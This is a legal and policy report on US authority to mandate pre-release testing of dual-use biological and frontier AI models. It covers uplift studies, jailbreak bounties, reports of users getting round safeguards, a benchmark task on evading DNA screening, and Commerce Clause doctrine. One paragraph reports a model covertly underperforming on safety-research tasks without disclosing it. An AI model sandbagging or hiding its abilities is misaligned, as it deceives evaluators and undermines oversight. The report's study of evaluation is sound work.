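# Legal authority for mandatory pre-release evaluation of dual-use AI models

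## Dual-use biological models, safety tests and the legal questions

Mandatory pre-release evaluation is a legal duty on the developer of an artificial intelligence (AI) model to test it for dangerous capabilities, or have outsiders audit it, before other people can use it. It is most often discussed for dual-use models, which serve legitimate purposes but could also contribute to serious harm. In biology, software that helps one laboratory design a vaccine may help someone else work towards a weapon. Several American developers already test for such dangers, under rules that they wrote themselves and can change. Whether the United States Congress or a state legislature may impose evaluation by statute depends heavily on the statute's design, since a duty to publish test results raises quite different legal objections from a ban on release without a permit.

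### General-purpose and biological models

A general-purpose model learns from broad data and can perform many tasks. The usual example is the large language model behind a chatbot, which a student might use harmlessly to learn how vaccines work. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, trace this generality to how the model is trained. Developers hide words in ordinary text and have the model fill in the gaps, with no further task in mind. In the process, the model builds an internal representation of language that is also useful for drafting legal documents, writing code or telling children's stories. Other people can then fine-tune the finished model, which means training it a little further on their own data, without knowing how the original developer built it. The developer may never learn what they did with it.

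A biological model learns mainly from biological data, such as DNA or protein sequences, and predicts or designs them. The best-known harmless example is AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reports that researchers also used protein sequence models during the COVID-19 pandemic to speed up work on vaccines and treatments. Newer biological models generate sequences as well as predict their properties. One is Evo 2, a genome model trained on roughly nine trillion base pairs of DNA.

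The boundary between the two kinds is less clear than the definitions suggest, because engineers increasingly connect chatbot models to specialist scientific software, letting them plan experiments and run the tools themselves. Chan and colleagues point out that such a combination can do more than the chatbot model alone, and can provide help that restrictions on that model would have blocked. Testing only the chatbot model may therefore miss important capabilities of the combination.

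Both kinds are dual-use because beneficial and harmful work in biology draw on much the same knowledge, equipment and materials. In an early demonstration from chemistry, researchers used a drug-discovery model to list tens of thousands of candidate toxic molecules within hours. Turning such a list into a weapon would take much more work. *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, stresses that someone must still physically make and test a biological design before anyone knows whether it works. Chan and colleagues know of no published study in which AI designed a new human pathogen from end to end and experiments confirmed the result. A regulator therefore needs to know how much better people do at a task with the model than with the other resources open to them, a difference specialists call uplift.

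### Evaluation, red-teaming and audit

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, or of how well its safeguards hold. Some evaluations resemble exams, such as the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about laboratory troubleshooting. The leading model scored 43.8% on it, while virologists answering within their own specialities scored 22.1%. Other evaluations measure uplift directly, by comparing people who have a model with people who have only the internet. In a randomized study of 153 people, access to language models from mid-2025 did not significantly improve novices' ability to complete laboratory tasks, although critics have since argued that studies of this type understate the risk. In a 2026 study of computer tasks, however, novices with a model were 4.16 times more accurate than novices without one. Chan and colleagues, who collect these figures, warn against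 comparing them directly because the studies measure different things. The choice of test may determine the result, so a statute that requires developers to test for biological risk without specifying how leaves the important decision to whoever picks the test.

Red-teaming is testing in which people or programs try to elicit harmful behaviour from a model. The Congressional Research Service reports that OpenAI has offered up to $50,000 to outsiders who find a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats all of ChatGPT's biological safeguards. Red-teaming can prove that a model has a weakness, but failing to find one is only weak evidence of safety, since the next attacker may be more inventive.

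An audit is an outside check on whether a developer followed its rules or controlled its risks adequately. The auditor may not test the model, and may rely instead on records, interviews and the developer's written commitments.

Policymakers based many of their expectations about such checks on older, single-task AI, such as software that scores loan applicants. Wang and colleagues explain that an evaluator of such software knows its purpose, can bound its inputs, and can expect a second evaluator to reproduce the result. None of this is true of general-purpose models. A mandate confined to biological weapons partly reduces the problem because it specifies the harm to look for, but nobody can test a model in every conversation it might have or after every adaptation someone might make.

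### Hosted access and open-weight release

A model's weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine what it outputs. With hosted access, the developer keeps the weights on its own computers and users send requests over the internet, so the developer can filter requests, block a user or withdraw the model. This control is imperfect. In September 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported that individuals had got round its biological safeguards, including some meant to exclude users in certain regions. The Congressional Research Service notes that Anthropic described the individuals as working scientists and did not assert that they intended harm.

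When a developer releases a model's weights openly, anyone can download them, and in practice nobody can take them back. Such openness is common in biology. Chan and colleagues cite an analysis that counted 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries and examined 57 of the most advanced. Of those 57, 82.5% had at least one open-source component, and 61.5% of the tools that the analysts classed as potentially dangerous were fully open. The analysts found no correlation between a tool's potential for misuse and how freely people could obtain it. The developers of Evo 2 tried to build a safeguard into the weights by leaving viruses known to infect humans out of the training data, but other researchers later fine-tuned the model and restored a modest part of the missing ability. Once an open model's weights are out, its developer can no longer act on a bad test result, so the timing of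 a test matters more for open models than for hosted ones.

### Four strengths of mandate

Mandates differ in how much they leave to the developer. The mildest requires a developer to publish information such as its safety rules or the results of any tests it has run. A developer that ran no tests would have little to publish but would still comply. A testing mandate, by contrast, requires certain evaluations to take place. An audit mandate gives an outsider access to the developer's records and perhaps to the model itself. The strictest mandate, an approval requirement, makes release unlawful until an authority or licensed body consents.

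A legislature can require tests before release and still let the developer decide whether to release the model, even after a worrying result. An approval requirement gives that decision to someone else. The difference matters greatly in American law because courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, a rule that forbids expression before it occurs or until an official permits it. A duty to publish avoids that objection but raises another, compelled speech, which is the complaint that the state is forcing someone to say something.

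Actual proposals combine these duties. Anthropic's framework of June 2026, as the Congressional Research Service describes it, would have developers test their models, mitigate catastrophic risks, publish their findings and answer to a government agency. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's critique of OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework, identifies a problem that affects most such packages. It argues that the blueprint presents its obligations as a list although several depend on others, and that the severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits rely on methods that do not yet exist. Auditors would therefore have no written standard to apply to developers.

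*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, compares several state bills up to June 2026. It concludes that bills close to existing industry practice became law, while the most demanding ones gained little support.

### Three example models

Bills usually identify frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, by how much computation was used to train them. The common threshold is 10^26 operations. The following three hypothetical models fall on either side of it.

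A large company trains a chatbot model with 3×10^26 operations, three times the threshold, and offers it only through hosted access. The company has lawyers and a safety team, and it can switch the model off.

A university laboratory trains a genome model and publishes the weights alongside a scientific paper. Training took 2×10^24 operations, one-fiftieth of the threshold, but the model deals only with DNA, and the laboratory cannot recall it once the weights are public.

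A small firm might fine-tune another company's open-weight frontier model for its own product. The firm's training run would be tiny, and the firm might know little about how the original developer built or tested the model. Whether the fine-tuned version is a frontier model under the statute depends on whose training operations count.

A rule written with the company in mind may not cover the university at all and may cover the small firm only by accident. The three developers would also raise different objections in court. The company might object to the cost and to the exposure of its trade secrets. The university would probably argue that releasing its model is publishing research, and the firm could object to being held responsible for a model it did not make.

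### How a US court would approach a mandate

A developer who sues to stop a mandate raises up to three questions, in logical order: whether the government had the power to make the rule, whether the rule infringes a right if the government did have that power, and how strictly the court should examine the government's reasons.

The first question is whether the government had the power to make the rule, because a rule made without that power is invalid, however sensible it may be. Congress has only the powers the Constitution grants it, so its lawyers must point to one of them, most likely the power to regulate interstate commerce. States have a general power to legislate for health and safety, so a challenger to a state law will often argue instead that federal law preempts (displaces) it. If an agency imposed the rule, the court looks for a statute that authorized the agency to do so.

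The constitutional rights at issue depend on which part of the mandate is challenged. Duties to publish and holds on release raise free speech questions under the First Amendment. Audits and inspections may fall under the Fourth Amendment's limits on searches, and forced disclosure of trade secrets may fall under the Fifth Amendment's protection of property. A challenger rarely wins just by showing that a rule burdens a right, because the government may still justify the burden. How strong that justification must be depends on the level of scrutiny the court applies, and American courts mostly use three levels.

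Rational-basis review is the most lenient standard and applies to ordinary economic regulation. A law stands if legislators could reasonably have believed it would serve some legitimate aim. The challenger bears the burden of proof, and the government need not prove the law works. In *Williamson v. Lee Optical* (1955), the Supreme Court upheld an Oklahoma law that stopped opticians from fitting lenses without a prescription, though the justices accepted that the requirement might often be wasteful.

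Under intermediate scrutiny, the burden shifts to the government to show that the law advances an important aim. In speech cases, that aim must be unrelated to suppressing ideas, and the law must not burden substantially more speech than necessary. In the classic case, *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a man who had burned his draft card in protest, reasoning that the government needed the cards to run the draft.

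Few laws survive strict scrutiny, which requires a law to serve a compelling government interest and be narrowly tailored to it. A law fails this test if a less restrictive one would work as well. Courts apply strict scrutiny to most laws that regulate speech based on its content, among other cases. In *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), the Supreme Court used it to strike down an Arizona town's sign code that restricted signs giving directions to a church service more than political signs.

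Few judges would doubt that preventing a biological attack is a compelling government interest. The dispute would be over whether the required tests detect the danger and whether a narrower rule would work as well. The outcome may depend on the level of scrutiny. Immature test methods and mixed evidence on uplift would matter little on rational-basis review, since a legislature may act on a reasonable guess, but under strict scrutiny the same weaknesses would count heavily against the government.

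A court may also strike down a mandate's hold on release but leave its duty to test in place, if the rest of the statute can operate without the hold. A developer may challenge the statute in all its applications or only as it applies to that developer. With the second kind of challenge, the university in the example could win while the company remained bound.

### The law in December 2026

As of early December 2026, no federal statute requires AI developers to evaluate their models before release. The Congressional Research Service reported on 16 November that Congress had enacted no legislation establishing broad regulatory authority over AI, and the June 2026 executive order set up only voluntary reviews, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026). The bill closest to such a requirement is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a bipartisan House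 bill on transparency, audits and emergency orders. Its sponsors introduced it on 23 July and it went to two committees the same day, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). On 19 November one of those sponsors, Representative Lori Trahan, released a summary of an updated version ahead of the full text, in a statement carried by Targeted News Service. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported in mid-September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. By the end of that month, bipartisan Senate talks on AI safety had stalled, according to Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026). Bills that do not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. The states have moved faster. Illinois legislators had already passed a frontier model safety bill when Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte released an earlier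 federal discussion draft in June 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. That draft proposed to preempt state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

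## The policy case for testing before release, and the case against it

The argument for testing before release has four premises: models can materially help people cause mass harm, tests can detect this capability, developers left to themselves will test too little, and holding the developer liable afterwards comes too late because nobody can undo a deadly outbreak or recall an open-weight release. The case for a mandate needs all four. Someone who accepts the danger but doubts the tests might prefer to fund research, and someone who trusts the developers might leave them alone.

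In *AI and biosecurity: The need for governance*, published in *Science* in August 2024, Doni Bloomfield, Jaspreet Pannu and colleagues made an early case for mandatory testing. They wanted governments to require evaluation of advanced biological models for pandemic-scale dangers, but only if the models were trained with very large computing resources or on especially sensitive data. That limit would have exempted most academic work. Most of the evidence gathered since then concerns chatbots.

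### Help on paper and help in the laboratory

The largest trial in a real laboratory is the 153-person study mentioned earlier, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). It randomly assigned people with minimal laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading chatbot models of mid-2025, with the models' safety filters off. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete tasks that stood in for steps in producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) finished the core sequence, as did five of the 76 without (6.6%).

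With so few successes, that null result is weak evidence. The researchers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to finish. At the completion rates they observed, they calculated that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that a model raised success on a typical task 1.42-fold, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 (a moderate hindrance) to 2.62 (a large benefit).

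One explanation for the null result is tacit knowledge, the know-how that people acquire through practice and that text conveys badly. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) suggests that wrong advice from the models probably also explains part of the failure. For this reanalysis, the biosecurity organization SecureBio and the research institute RAND examined the trial's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. On one task, the original trial had counted 56 people with models as choosing the right materials, and only 12 of them went on to succeed, which suggested that the obstacle was poor manual skill. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used an approach that could have worked, which raises the success rate to 41%. Models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes found in the transcripts.

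A smaller pilot gives weak evidence of uplift. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) gave ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory a routine task with harmless bacteria. Three of the five with an AI model finished at the first attempt, compared with one of the five without. With so few participants, the difference is not statistically significant, and experts helped participants who got stuck. The paper also reports that three of the five in the control group had succeeded after a second attempt, but it describes only two.

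The effect is much larger on computer-based tasks. The 4.16-fold gain in accuracy reported earlier (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87) comes from *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), in which 57 novices had up to 13 hours for the hardest problems. Novices with models outscored experts on three of the four task sets that had expert scores. The study randomized only some of its participants, and ten alternated between working with and without a model. Models working alone often did better than the novices using them, so more skilled users might have gained more.

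The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in December 2025, gives a similar figure for written laboratory protocols. Non-experts with frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol compared with those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). If one in five people had succeeded with the internet alone, for example, a little over half would have succeeded with a model. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that the institute's internal studies also found that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks when they have a model, which would contradict the more pessimistic reading of the American trial. The institute gave few details of those studies.

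Models also do well when they work alone rather than helping a novice. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) compared eight frontier models with paid, qualified biologists working without AI on three computer-based tasks in DNA design and laboratory automation. The biologists spent a total of 175 hours and averaged 0.33, 0.22 and 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. Every model beat the median biologist, and some had perfect scores on two of the tasks. Three models refused every attempt at the third task, so their ability on it is unknown. The human sample was small, with between 9 and 13 submissions per task, and the biologists also had to be competent programmers.

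Chan and colleagues cite two older planning studies, an OpenAI test with 100 participants and a RAND red-team exercise. Neither found that GPT-4-generation models made a statistically significant difference. The tasks differed too much from those in later studies for a clean comparison, but the change from no detectable effect to large effects on written work within about two years is hard to attribute to chance.

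There is now good evidence that AI models materially help with the intellectual part of the work, while help with the physical part is plausible but unproven. SecureBio's staff worked on ABC-Bench, the 57-person study and the reanalysis, so much of the more alarming evidence comes from one organization. The trials also don't measure the chance of an attack. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a repeat of the laboratory trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. That is a considered guess about a result nobody has yet obtained.

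### What a test can settle before release

A developer deciding whether to release a model needs an answer within weeks, but the best evidence takes far longer to produce. METR (2026), a research organization that evaluates AI models, reports that the 153-person trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. The trial ended in August 2025 and its results appeared in February 2026, by which time developers had released better models. Requiring such a trial for every model could delay a product until its competitors had overtaken it.

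Benchmarks are much quicker, but they become less informative as models improve. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many biology tasks no longer distinguish between models, because nearly every model answers them correctly. A smaller set of hard tasks still does, and recent gains have been concentrated there. A statute that named particular benchmarks would therefore quickly go out of date.

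Someone must also decide what result counts as dangerous. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes how Amazon did this for one unreleased model. In the study, 527 non-experts wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, with or without the model. Experts graded the plans without knowing which group had written them. Under Amazon's rule, uplift is material only if the improvement is statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons, amounts to at least a tenth of the grading scale, and appears both when people write a plan from scratch and when they revise an existing one.

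No measure in biology met that rule. But the experts judged the model's instruction to be expert-level in 19% of the biology cases, above the researchers' 10% limit for that separate criterion. On this evidence, the model would comply with a statute that forbade "material uplift" but violate one that forbade "expert-level instruction". In the radiological category, the model did show material uplift. Amazon then changed the training and the content filters, tested again, and found the model below the threshold before releasing it more widely. This is the best published example of a pre-release test working as advocates of a mandate intend, but nobody carried out any of the plans, so the grades are expert opinion about what might have worked.

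If a rule counts only statistically significant uplift, a developer that wants a clean result has a reason to recruit few people, because small studies rarely reach significance. The choice of comparison also matters. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial that compared the company's new open-weight model with another open model and found no material uplift. The median score was zero in both groups, which may mean that neither model helps much or that the task was too hard to tell them apart. If every developer compares its model only with the last one released, each release may look harmless while the total help available keeps growing.

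The UK AISI found weaknesses in the safeguards of every system it tested, although one model took experts 40 times as much effort to break as another released six months earlier. A model may also perform below its ability in a test. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model completed about 10% of graded items when the work was framed as safety research and about 16% when it was framed as capabilities research. The model did not disclose that it was holding back. These were coding tasks, and nobody has shown the same behaviour in a biology test, but an evaluator could no longer rule it out.

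### Why developers may test too little

The economic argument for mandatory testing is that a developer receives the revenue from a release but would bear only a small part of the harm from a biological attack. In a hypothetical case, if testing a model and acting on the result lowered the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by one in 100,000, the test would be worth $10 million to society. A company with $10 billion in assets cannot lose more than that, so the test would be worth at most $100,000 to its shareholders, and they would not pay for a $1.9 million trial. For a firm with $10 million in assets, the test would be worth at most $100. Competition further discourages testing, because a developer that tests for longer than its rivals loses customers to them.

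The calculation leaves out reputation, the wish to avoid regulation, and employees' consciences, which evidently have some influence. Amazon paid for a study larger than any government has published, and an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, helped to fund the 153-person trial. In *Anthropic report*, a physician's commentary on five cases of worrying research that Anthropic disclosed in September, Gounder (2026) notes that the company blocked the work although no law required it to.

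But voluntary testing is uneven. Gupta and colleagues mention that reviewers compared developers' reports with a common standard for chemical and biological evaluations and found that none fully met it. Outsiders therefore cannot easily tell a careful test from a careless one, and a developer that spends more on testing gets little credit for it. These problems support a duty to test to a common standard and report the results. They are a weaker argument for requiring approval, since existing studies suggest that at least some developers act on bad results.

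### Why liability may come too late

The usual legal remedy for underinvestment in safety is liability. A company that must pay for the harm it causes has a reason to prevent that harm, and no official has to decide in advance which products are safe. Liability works badly for biological weapons, partly because the damages could exceed anything the developer could pay. Victims would also have to prove that the model made the difference, when the attacker may have used several models as well as textbooks. Courts are often reluctant to hold a supplier responsible for someone else's deliberate crime. Compulsory insurance could help cover the damages, but it would not help victims prove their case, and it could not compensate the people who died.

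The case for testing before release is strongest for open weights, because nobody can recall them after release, whereas a developer that waits can still release them later. But delay keeps the model from researchers who would have used it to design vaccines. A company can withdraw a hosted model, so a legislature might reasonably allow its release while longer tests continue.

One objection to testing both kinds of model is that someone else will soon release a similar one. The UK AISI's report put the gap between closed and open models at four to eight months, and Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that it had narrowed to about three. The best open-weight models are Chinese, and Congress has little power over what a Chinese laboratory publishes. An American hold on release would therefore delay the spread of similar models by months,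 and whether that delay is worthwhile depends on what governments do in that time.

### Making the weapon, and screening DNA orders

Many critics would direct the effort elsewhere, because physically producing a biological design still takes skills, equipment and materials that a chatbot cannot supply. *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026), an article in MIT Technology Review's Japanese edition, reports that quite a few scientists consider existing measures sufficient.

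*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026), another SecureBio publication, replies that critics treat very different skills as a single barrier. People can learn basic manual techniques in days with a teacher or weeks without one, but learning to diagnose a failure that nobody has documented takes years. The SecureBio scientists argue that the simplest routes to misuse need only the basic skills. They base this on informed judgement from about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, not on measurement. The laboratory trial only partly fits their view. Just nine of 153 novices finished the core tasks, despite eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. But far more than expected learned to keep cells alive, which Hong and colleagues had thought would be hard because it depends on tacit knowledge.

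Automation may lower the barrier further. In the ABC-Bench study, a laboratory robot following instructions written by a model assembled DNA correctly in all three attempts. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, describes a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn plain-language requests into experiments. People still had to build and stock the laboratory and intervene when equipment failed, and Turner notes that the work does not show that novices could do anything dangerous there.

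The most developed alternative to testing models is screening orders for synthetic DNA. Chan and colleagues call DNA synthesis a control point because it is where a digital sequence, however it was designed, becomes a physical molecule. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (S. 3741), a bipartisan Senate bill from January 2026, would direct the Commerce Department to write rules requiring DNA suppliers to make these checks, but would not regulate AI models.

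Screening has two advantages over model testing. It applies equally to buyers who used a hosted American model, a Chinese open-weight model or no model at all, and it imposes nothing on a university that publishes a genome model. But AI can make screening less effective. Many screening systems look for similarity to known threats, and Chan and colleagues warn that AI-assisted design can produce sequences that work the same way but look different. One of the ABC-Bench tasks measured whether models could get past screening. Models did worse on this task than on the other two, but those that attempted it still outperformed the median biologist. Customers can also increasingly make DNA on their own benchtop machines. Supporters of a mandate conclude that the country needs both screening and model testing, and the practical case for both is good, because testing new models could help screeners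 learn what to look for.

Even if S. 3741 never passes, a developer challenging a hold on release could cite it in court as a less restrictive way to prevent the same harm. The bill regulates the sale of a physical product, which raises few free speech questions.

### Use inside companies, and the burden on research

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, has criticized release rules for a different reason, which is that they miss what companies do with their models internally. The large company in the example might use its chatbot model in its own research for months before selling access to anyone. If an employee, or a thief who copied the weights, used the model in a biological attack during those months, a release rule would not yet have required any testing. Chan and colleagues treat insiders as a distinct danger because insiders can bypass the monitoring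 that catches outsiders. Congress could instead require testing before extensive internal use. That deadline would be harder to enforce, because outsiders can see a release but not a decision to let staff start using a model.

Testing is a greater burden for small developers than for large ones. Amazon invited more than 7,000 people to get 527 participants for its study, and recruited dozens of experts to supervise and grade them. A university laboratory could not run a study like that, and a small firm that fine-tunes a model might spend more on the evaluation than on the product. A legislature could reduce the cost by requiring quick automated tests first and human trials only after a worrying score, by having a government body run the tests, or by exempting smaller models.

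The university may even pay for testing that yields no useful information. All the human trials described above studied chatbots, mostly used by novices, who would have little idea what to do with a genome model. The realistic concern is that the model might save a trained biologist months of work, a case these trials barely examined. Chan and colleagues also find that techniques for making general-purpose models refuse harmful requests transfer poorly to biological models. Bloomfield and colleagues' 2024 proposal targets biological models, for which the evidence is still thinnest.

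### Why a court would examine the evidence

If a developer sues, a court that applies more than rational-basis review will have to weigh the same evidence to decide whether the danger is real and whether the rule reduces it.

*Turner Broadcasting v. FCC* shows how much this record can matter. Cable companies had challenged a federal law that required them to carry local television stations. In 1994 the Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny and sent the case back because the government had not shown that local stations were in genuine danger. The parties spent eighteen months gathering tens of thousands of pages of evidence, and in 1997 the Court upheld the law by five votes to four. The majority accepted that Congress may act on reasonable predictions without waiting for certainty.

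California lost *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), in which it defended a ban on selling violent video games to children. Applying strict scrutiny, the Supreme Court found that the state's studies showed at most a correlation between games and aggression. It also asked why California had not restricted other violent media, since a law that leaves out much of a problem may have some other purpose.

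A challenger to an AI mandate would use both parts of that reasoning. The challenger would argue that the largest laboratory trial found no significant benefit from models, that a release rule does not cover internal use or foreign models, and that Congress is already considering a DNA screening bill that would restrict no one's speech. The government would cite the results on written tasks and the reanalysis of the laboratory trial, and would add that nobody can ethically run the experiment that would settle the matter. It could also cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving designated terrorist groups even peaceful training and advice, and deferred to the other branches' judgement about how the groups might exploit it.

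The government's case would be strongest against a developer about to publish the weights of a frontier chatbot model, because there is evidence of uplift and published weights cannot be recalled. Against a company that hosts its model, the government would have to explain why monitoring and withdrawal are not enough. Against a university with a genome model, it could offer expert opinion and a few laboratory demonstrations, but no trial showing how much such a model helps anyone. Congress could fund such trials before it legislates. At the price of the last uplift trial, several would cost less than $10 million in total.

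## Where Congress gets the power to impose a mandate

The Constitution does not list public safety or the regulation of science among Congress's powers, so a federal mandate needs some other basis. In *Submitted Statement of Kevin Frazier*, the legal scholar Frazier (2025) told a House subcommittee that threats such as AI-assisted bioweapons put frontier models "squarely and exclusively" under national authority. He was arguing against state regulation, and his statement relies more on the founders' general design than on any listed power, although a court would want a listed power.

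Congress usually regulates industries under the Commerce Clause, which gives it power over commerce with foreign nations and among the states. A treaty on biological weapons offers another basis. Congress can also set some conditions for developers who accept federal research money.

### Commerce and the activities that affect it

In *United States v. Lopez* (1995), the Supreme Court sorted what Congress may regulate under the Commerce Clause into three categories: the channels of interstate commerce, such as highways; the vehicles, people and things that move in that commerce; and activities within a single state that substantially affect interstate commerce.

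Most litigation is about these local activities. Lopez was a student who broke a federal law by taking a handgun into his Texas school. Government lawyers argued that gun crime raises insurance costs and that frightened pupils learn less and become less productive workers. The Court struck the law down because carrying a gun is not an economic activity and because the government's reasoning would let Congress regulate almost anything. In *United States v. Morrison* (2000), it struck down a federal right to sue over gender-motivated violence, although Congress had collected extensive evidence of what such violence costs the economy. An AI mandate that relied only on the enormous cost of a biological attack might fail for the same reason, so Congress would do better to rely on the business of building and supplying models.

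Once an activity counts as economic, the size of one person's contribution hardly matters. In *Wickard v. Filburn* (1942), an Ohio farmer had exceeded his federal wheat quota and said the extra wheat was for use on his own farm. The Court upheld the penalty because many farmers doing the same would together reduce demand for wheat. *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005) applied this method, called aggregation, to two Californians who used home-grown marijuana as medicine, as state law allowed. Neither sold it, but the Court classed producing and consuming a commodity as economic activity. It also accepted that home-grown marijuana might leak into the national market and undermine the federal ban.

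Judges ask only whether Congress had a rational basis for finding an effect on commerce, so the mixed evidence on uplift would matter little here.

A recent appeal applied these tests to a reporting duty. The Corporate Transparency Act requires many companies to tell the Treasury who owns them, and a trade association argued that Congress had no power to demand this. The Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected the challenge in *National Small Business United v. U.S. Department of the Treasury* (Brasher, 2025). Judge Brasher reasoned that companies exist to do business and that Congress had rationally concluded that anonymous corporate dealings, taken together, substantially affect interstate commerce. Challengers in a parallel Texas case argued in their *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* that the Act regulates corporations "merely because they exist under state law". The Supreme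 Court declined to hear either case on the first day of its 2026 term, according to MLex's *Corporate Transparency Act cases declined by US Supreme Court* (2026). Developers can infer little from that refusal, because the government had told the justices that a new rule exempting Americans from reporting might make the trade association's claims moot, according to MLex's *New rule may render Corporate Transparency Act case moot*.

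### Regulating activity and compelling it

The Commerce Clause lets Congress regulate people who take part in commerce, but not force others to take part. In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), five justices concluded that the clause did not authorize the Affordable Care Act's requirement that most Americans carry health insurance, because the requirement applied to people who had stayed out of the insurance market. The requirement survived only because a different majority upheld it as a tax.

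*NFIB* would give a developer only a weak argument against a duty to hire an outside auditor. Hiring the auditor is also a forced purchase, but the developer chose to build a model, and the audit is a condition of that activity, much as crash testing is for a carmaker. Brasher gave a similar answer to the claim that the Corporate Transparency Act regulates inactivity, pointing out that the Act applies to businesses already active in commerce. The objection would be stronger if Congress required a company that had left the AI business to keep paying for audits, or forced biologists to work as evaluators when they had never built a model.

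### The commerce wording of the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act builds the link to commerce into its definitions. Under the July text on Representative Lori Trahan's website, the Act covers a model only if someone makes it available or uses it "in interstate or foreign commerce". A developer must operate in such commerce to count as a frontier developer, and deploying a model means making it available to a third party in such commerce. This wording is a jurisdictional element, which lets a court check the link to commerce case by case and makes it much harder for a challenger to have the whole statute struck down. Brasher held that an economic regulation does not need such an element, so including one gives the Act extra protection.

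The drafters, however, chose a narrow phrase. Courts read "affecting commerce" as invoking Congress's full power over commerce, and "in commerce" as covering only what is part of the flow of interstate commerce. In *Gulf Oil v. Copp Paving* (1974), the Supreme Court held that antitrust provisions with the narrower wording did not apply to firms that made and sold asphalt within California, even though builders used the asphalt in interstate highways. In 2007 a federal appeals court overturned a child pornography conviction because prosecutors had proved that the defendant used the internet but not that the images had crossed a state line. Congress then added "affecting" to that statute.

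A developer could similarly escape the FRONTIER Act without raising a constitutional question, by showing that its model stayed outside the interstate flow. Congress could close most of this gap by writing "in or affecting" commerce into the bill. The bill as introduced also has no findings on how frontier models affect commerce. Congress need not include findings, but Brasher's opinion drew on those behind the Corporate Transparency Act, and the *Lopez* majority remarked on the absence of findings in that case.

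### The three example models

The large company is an easy case because it sells access to its chatbot model across state lines. The product does not have to be tangible. In *Reno v. Condon* (2000), a unanimous Supreme Court treated the information in drivers' records, which states were selling to businesses, as an article of commerce. The small firm also sells a product. Congress can regulate it even if it is tiny or all its customers live in one state, because courts consider the combined effect of all similar sales on interstate commerce.

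The university gives its genome model away. The FRONTIER Act would not cover the model, which is neither general-purpose nor above the computing threshold, but a broader statute might. The university could point out in its defence that the Corporate Transparency Act exempts nonprofits, which Brasher counted as evidence that the Act regulates commerce.

The government would probably still win. *Raich* shows that an activity can be economic without a sale. In *Camps Newfound/Owatonna v. Town of Harrison* (1997), the Supreme Court rejected the argument that a children's camp fell outside the Commerce Clause because it was a nonprofit. Weights on a public website cross a state line whenever someone in another state downloads them, and a company may build a product on them instead of paying for a competing model. Congress's findings about free biological models would benefit most from evidence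 of such commercial use.

A model that never leaves its developer is harder to classify as interstate commerce. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to send the Commerce Department a summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months. If a company uses the model to write software or design drugs that it will sell, that use is part of its business. If employees in several states send requests to the model, those requests cross state lines. The government could also use the leakage argument from *Raich*, since a thief might copy the weights and circulate them. This argument is strongest when the rules on internal use are part of a wider scheme that also governs release. It would be weakest against a hobbyist who trained a model on one machine out of curiosity and shared it with nobody. A court might think that case closer to carrying a gun near a school,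 as in *Lopez*, than to growing wheat, as in *Wickard*.

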